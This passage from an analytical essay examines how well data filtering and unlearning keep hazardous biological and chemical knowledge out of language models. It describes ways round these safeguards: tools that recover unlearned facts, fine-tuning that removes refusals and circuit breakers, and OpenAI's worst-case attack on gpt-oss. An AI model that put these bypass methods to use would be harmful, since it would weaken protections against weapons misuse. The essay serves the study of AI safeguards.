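Agents weaken this reply, because they can do the searching. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as web search. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, distinguish three places from which an agent can get a fact: the model's weights, a memory that persists between conversations, and its tools. They define how recoverable the fact is by the worst case:

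recoverability = the highest expected recovery over all routes and permitted strategies

By this definition, removing a fact from the weights achieves nothing if the agent can easily look it up. Stored copies are a problem too. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting a text from the current prompt doesn't remove material the system has already derived from it.

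In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about real public figures from Qwen-3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested it with and without tools. The scores measure how much of the reference answer appears in the model's response, so a lower score means more forgetting.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
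| Gradient ascent (raising the loss on the facts) | 45.8 | 61.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 51.1 | 67.1 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.6 | 68.6 |

The two preference methods train the model to make its original answers less likely. With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than the original model did without them. In a second test, on the contents of books, negative preference optimisation cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

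Chen, Liu and colleagues describe this as recovery of the forgotten knowledge, which is fair if the concern is what a user can get. But tools also raised the original model's score by 16.9 points, slightly more than they raised the scores of two of the four unlearned models. With tools, the unlearned models scored 6 to 13.5 points below the original, so unlearning still had some effect. Facts about celebrities are also much easier to look up than specialised laboratory knowledge.

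They then used rewards to train the unlearned models not to look for the forgotten facts. A safe refusal earned 1 point, searching for the target lost 0.5 points even if the answer never turned up, and revealing the answer lost 2. For the model treated with negative preference optimisation, the score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. This training suppresses a behaviour, and Chen, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model. An attacker who could fine-tune the model might well make it search again.

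None of these experiments compares filtered and unfiltered agents searching the scientific literature, which is the important comparison for CBRN knowledge. An agent with virology knowledge is better at choosing search terms and judging which results to trust. If a filtered agent were much worse at searching, isolation would still offer some protection even when the documents were public.

### Working out facts that nobody supplied

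A model may also be able to deduce a missing fact from others it retains. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. It can easily infer the missing fact from those two.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Let *K* be all the facts a model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The unlearning of a fact *k* is deep if

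*k* does not follow from *K* \ *U* by the rules in *R*

where *K* \ *U* means the facts that remain. If the model has lost *k* but could still deduce it, the unlearning is superficial.

Current methods do badly by this standard. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested them with questions that approach a removed fact through different chains of reasoning, and found that the fact often leaked. Questions that required several steps sometimes recovered it more easily than direct ones. Reasoning models can also reveal a removed fact in the intermediate steps they write before answering, so *REDaCT* (2026) requires unlearning to keep the fact out of both the written reasoning and the answer.

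Filtering could fail in a similar way during training, if a model pieces together a deleted fact from hints scattered across the remaining documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this. The researchers gave Paris, Tokyo and three other cities code names such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance or direction from known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement gave the coded city's real name. When asked afterwards which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, the model picked the right answer at well above the baseline rate, without writing out any reasoning. Models also learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, and the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

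GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues used to compare them, but the ability to infer unstated facts was unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns. The tests also made inference easier by supplying thousands of statements that pointed to the missing fact. A fact deleted from a pretraining corpus is unlikely to leave that many behind. The models' pretraining data also contained a great deal about Paris, so they only had to match the code name to a familiar city. Inferring a virology fact that no document states would be harder.

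Those models date from 2024, and later ones are better at related tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots and used them to work out which chatbot had produced sample text. It succeeded for only some of the chatbots' behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all of them. *Think Fast* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on tasks they had to complete without writing out their reasoning. The best could complete tasks of just over 3 minutes half the time, and that length had doubled about every 373 days. An attacker has no reason to impose this restriction, and models can handle much longer problems when they reason in writing.

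A strong model could often deduce missing general principles, but usually not the results of experiments. Much of practical biology consists of such results, because researchers find out by trial which strain grows well or which procedure fails. A reasoning model could narrow down the possibilities, but the user would have to test its guesses in a laboratory. Filtering should therefore withhold detailed experimental findings more effectively than general principles.

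*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a model, together with the knowledge that directly supports it, and asking the model to derive the result again from more basic facts. The proposal is meant to test whether AI can make discoveries, but the same experiment would directly measure how well isolation holds up when a model tries to infer the missing knowledge. No published study appears to have tried it on a reasoning model trained on filtered data.

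### When misuse and research need the same facts

One way to keep a model from inferring a removed fact is to remove the facts that support it too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that finds chains of reasoning that could lead a model to the target fact and joins them into a network. It then calculates a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain to the target. This produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, while preserving the model's usefulness.

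That works if the supporting facts have few other uses. In the tiger example, removing "striped" also damages the model's understanding of zebras. Entanglement is most serious when any possible removal would also take out knowledge the developer wants to keep. Unlike a filter's false positives, this problem can't be solved with a better classifier, because if the same sentence is useful for a vaccine and for a weapon, neither "hazardous" nor "harmless" is the right label.

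Viral vectors are a good example. Some vaccines use a virus, altered so that it doesn't cause disease, to carry a gene into a person's cells. The cells then make a protein that belongs to the real pathogen, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Designers of these vaccines have to know which viruses carry genes efficiently into which kinds of cell. That is also basic knowledge about how viruses infect people, and one of WMDP's published questions is about which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is in ordinary gene therapy textbooks.

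A document or token filter has to either remove this fact for both vaccine designers and attackers or keep it for both. Unlearning involves the same choice, and probably leaves the fact in the weights. Gradient routing could move the fact into reserved weights, but deleting them would remove it for everyone, possibly along with some related cell biology. Even then, a model that understood how different viruses get their genes into the cell nucleus could probably infer the fact, and a user could paste the textbook page into the prompt.

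GRAM, the method with removable modules, comes closest to a solution because developers can use it to give the fact to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from the public. But this works only if the model is hosted, and students and unapproved researchers would still lose access to the fact. Leaving something this common and useful in the model is probably the sensible choice.

Isolation is more promising for knowledge that misuse requires but ordinary research rarely needs. SecureBio argues that developers need to secure only a small part of biology, such as how to turn an agent into a weapon, and its BioTIER benchmark sorts the field into three domains graded by risk. Entanglement is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an attacker needs many pieces of knowledge. Removing one essential piece would be enough, provided that useful work could do without it and the attacker couldn't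 easily find it elsewhere. Identifying such pieces requires experts in weapons and in medicine and can't be left to a training method.

### Isolation as one layer

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering belongs in a layered defence, where each safeguard covers some of the others' gaps. The arithmetic looks very favourable. If three safeguards each fail against 10 per cent of attacks, and they fail independently, all three fail together in

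0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent of cases. But safeguards on the same model often fail together. With a downloaded model, a single fine-tuning run can undo both circuit breaking and refusals.

Layered defenses work better in a hosted model, where isolation makes the classifiers more useful. An attacker can use vague or disguised terms to ask for hazardous facts the model already knows. If the model lacks those facts, the attacker has to put them in the prompt or have the model retrieve them, and the provider can inspect both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* notes that fairly simple classifiers can flag harmful information in a prompt, whereas inferences inside the model are much harder to detect. The argument in *UnUnlearning* therefore supports combining isolation with input and output filtering rather than abandoning isolation.

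A model's ability to use supplied text can also help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only when a trusted user logs in. Unlike GRAM, this would need no special training, and the provider could add or remove papers at any time. The open-book results suggest that it would work for simple questions, but a model that has to look up everything about virology might still be less useful to a virologist than one that has learned the subject.

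An open-weight developer has fewer layers of protection to combine. Filtering at least forces an attacker to obtain the missing knowledge, and controls on laboratory materials and DNA orders don't depend on the model. The effectiveness of these measures also depends on other developers' choices. SecureBio warns that the strongest safeguards, which it finds in a handful of closed models, offer little practical security if capable open-weight models answer freely. Isolation also offers little security if someone who wants hazardous knowledge can download an equally capable unfiltered model instead of attacking a filtered one.

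## What model developers have done in practice

At least one large developer has filtered CBRN text out of the training data of models that anyone can download. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it had trained on trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed harmful text from the data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI has therefore used these filters for a hosted model as well as for open-weight ones.

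OpenAI's very short description of the filter omits the share of the text it removed, how it chose documents, and how often it was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues published all of this for their much smaller models.

Meta also filters its pretraining data. When it announced Muse Spark, a hosted model, in April 2026, it credited this filtering, later safety training and system-level guardrails for the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model still scores 88.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and 85.6 per cent on chemistry, close to GPT-5.4 (88.7 and 81.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.1 and 85.6). The filtering therefore left in most of the harmless biology that WMDP tests. Such scores could result from a narrow filter aimed only at text about weapons or from a filter that missed a great deal.

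Anthropic presents its work on isolation as research. It describes its CBRN filter as an earlier experiment and has not used GRAM in a production model. It is unclear from this whether Anthropic filters Claude's training data.

The most informative comparison comes from cybersecurity. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights, which it plans to publish by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5. The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently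 verified the scores, and they don't separate the effect of filtering the text from that of changing the tasks.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 10,000 times the roughly $100 that the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost.

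They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. They also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer biology questions from public and internal collections, including WMDP. They put extra work into training it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts.

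They then compared the result with a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
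| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It beat the human experts' score on the long answers but not on mistakes in procedures.

OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below the threshold too. OpenAI also judged that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. That judgment is fairly cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

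### Why the study can't isolate the filter's effect

The study measures what an attacker might get from gpt-oss, which was trained on filtered data. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have had to train a second gpt-oss on unfiltered data and attack it in the same way.

The closest comparison in the study is with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Besides applying the CBRN filter, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering had produced no "easy wins".

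The comparison with o4-mini tested the effect of halving the number of biology papers in the training data, which is very different from filtering. A model trained on half of the papers still encounters most of the important facts, because these appear in many papers, whereas a filter is meant to remove every document that contains them. The training data for o4-mini may well have gone through the same CBRN filter, which dates from GPT-4o, and if so the comparison can't show the filter's effect. The two models also differ in other ways.

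Web browsing makes the filter's effect even harder to see, because a model can look up facts it lacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals.

Wallace and colleagues also never trained the model on the documents that the filter had removed. Training on those documents is the obvious attack on a filtered model, and resembles what O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP papers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting the documents back might increase the model's capabilities further, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. They suggest that extra training on biology text may not bring quick gains, based on the o4-mini result, but that result is weak evidence about the filtered documents for the reasons above.

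The missing comparison would not have been very expensive for OpenAI. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth as many, so an unfiltered copy of it would have cost roughly $700,000, plus the cost of the later training that turns it into an assistant.

### What hosted and open-weight developers gain from filtering

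A developer that hosts its model has less reason to filter, because it can control access after release. Meta judged that, without safeguards, Muse Spark was likely to be "high risk" in chemistry and biology. It then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, so the knowledge could stay in the model.

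Keeping the knowledge in the model has commercial advantages. Meta says that it may offer researchers some of the dual-use capabilities through tiered access, which would be difficult if the model had never learned them. A developer that hosts its model can also change what the model refuses without repeating pretraining. Refusal rates vary widely between developers. SecureBio labelled 63 questions from a virology test as ones that a model should refuse. Meta's assistant refused 86.7 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6 per cent, GPT-5.4 refused 8.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 2.2 per cent.

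Open-weight developers lose these options at release. This should make filtering more attractive to them, but they also want their models to be good at biology. OpenAI promotes gpt-oss-120b partly on its health scores, which nearly match o3's, and hopes that open models will be especially useful for global health. A filter that removed much immunology or virology would make a model less useful for that purpose.

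Safety training disrupts the product less. On 15 October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and that it met the company's release criteria. But modification can remove safety training, and Meta can't monitor how people use the model on their own computers, as it can with the hosted Muse Spark.

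Developers can also keep their best model closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta at the launch, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology openly, for reasons of security and performance. Meta is keeping a newer model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

### When an unfiltered model is free to download

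An attacker will usually choose the most helpful model available. Suppose that a developer's model would have capability *C*ᵤ without filtering and *C*_f with it, and that the best rival model anyone can download has capability *C*ᵣ. The protection that the filter gives is then

benefit = max(*C*ᵤ, *C*ᵣ) − max(*C*_f, *C*ᵣ)

If filtering cuts a score from 80 to 60 and the best rival scores 50, the benefit is 20 points. If the best rival scores 70, the benefit is 10 points, and if it scores 80 or more, there is no benefit.

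Developers use the same reasoning to justify releases. In August 2026 Meta published a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, whose model card appears in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Meta argues that the model is unlikely to enable new threats, partly because larger open-weight models are more capable. Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Glimmer on all six chemistry and biology tests that Meta lists, including virology troubleshooting (48.0 to 37.0 per cent). Moonshot likewise said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

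The strongest competing model can change quickly. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI concluded, partly from their scores, that gpt-oss would add little to what competing models could already do.

Meta's tests of Muse Spark show how much can depend on one model. Meta's experts designed tasks around the obstacles that would normally stop an attacker, and counted how often each model's answer would possibly or probably help overcome them. Meta did not name the three open-weight models in the tests.

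| Obstacles | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 67% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological | 50% | 56% | 25% | 29% |
| Operational | 92% | 92% | 62% | 33% |

Each row covered at most 16 tasks, so small differences mean little. But model A was about as helpful as Muse Spark, and models B and C were far behind. An effective filter on an open version of Muse Spark could have made a large difference to attackers if only B and C had been available, but it would have made much less with A available. By the same logic, A was the most valuable model to filter.

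The argument that alternatives are already available is sound for a single release, but it becomes dangerous if every developer relies on it, because each can cite the others' models as a reason not to filter, and then nobody does. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach high risk even if no single release makes a clear difference, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

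The formula also uses a single number for capability, but an attacker could get facts from an older unfiltered model and use a newer filtered one to plan with them. People will still have the unfiltered models they have already downloaded, so filtering will help mainly when new models become much more capable than those.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily tell how much hazardous knowledge a hosted model contains if it refuses to answer, but they can remove an open-weight model's refusals and test it. For instance, anyone can check Meta's figure of 86.5 per cent for Muse Glimmer on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues' most strictly filtered model scored about 40 per cent, though it was also much weaker overall. A score as high as Muse Glimmer's rules out thorough removal of the biology that WMDP covers. A low score would be harder to interpret, since it could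 result from filtering, unlearning or general weakness.

Published weights don't show what a developer removed from the training data. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history opaque. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, code and data-collection method, but not its training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Without the data, outsiders can't measure a filter's recall or find out which harmless subjects it damaged.

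At OpenAI's invitation, the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss, but not the filter. They saw some unpublished details and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

A developer could let auditors label a random sample of the documents its filter kept, without publishing the data. It could also give them two versions of a small model to attack, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, like those O'Brien and colleagues released.

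### What governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. But a model that poses systemic risk has to meet all the requirements whatever its licence, according to TechCentral.ie. The European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its examples of safety measures include filtering and cleaning training data, refusal training, and staged access. The code does not require developers to filter CBRN text, and Meta has refused to sign it.

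In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that help find vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the measures are still a draft, open for public comment. They target cyberattacks and restrict exports, not training data. A comparable rule for biology would give open-weight developers a reason to filter their training data, but they could also comply by not exporting their strongest models.
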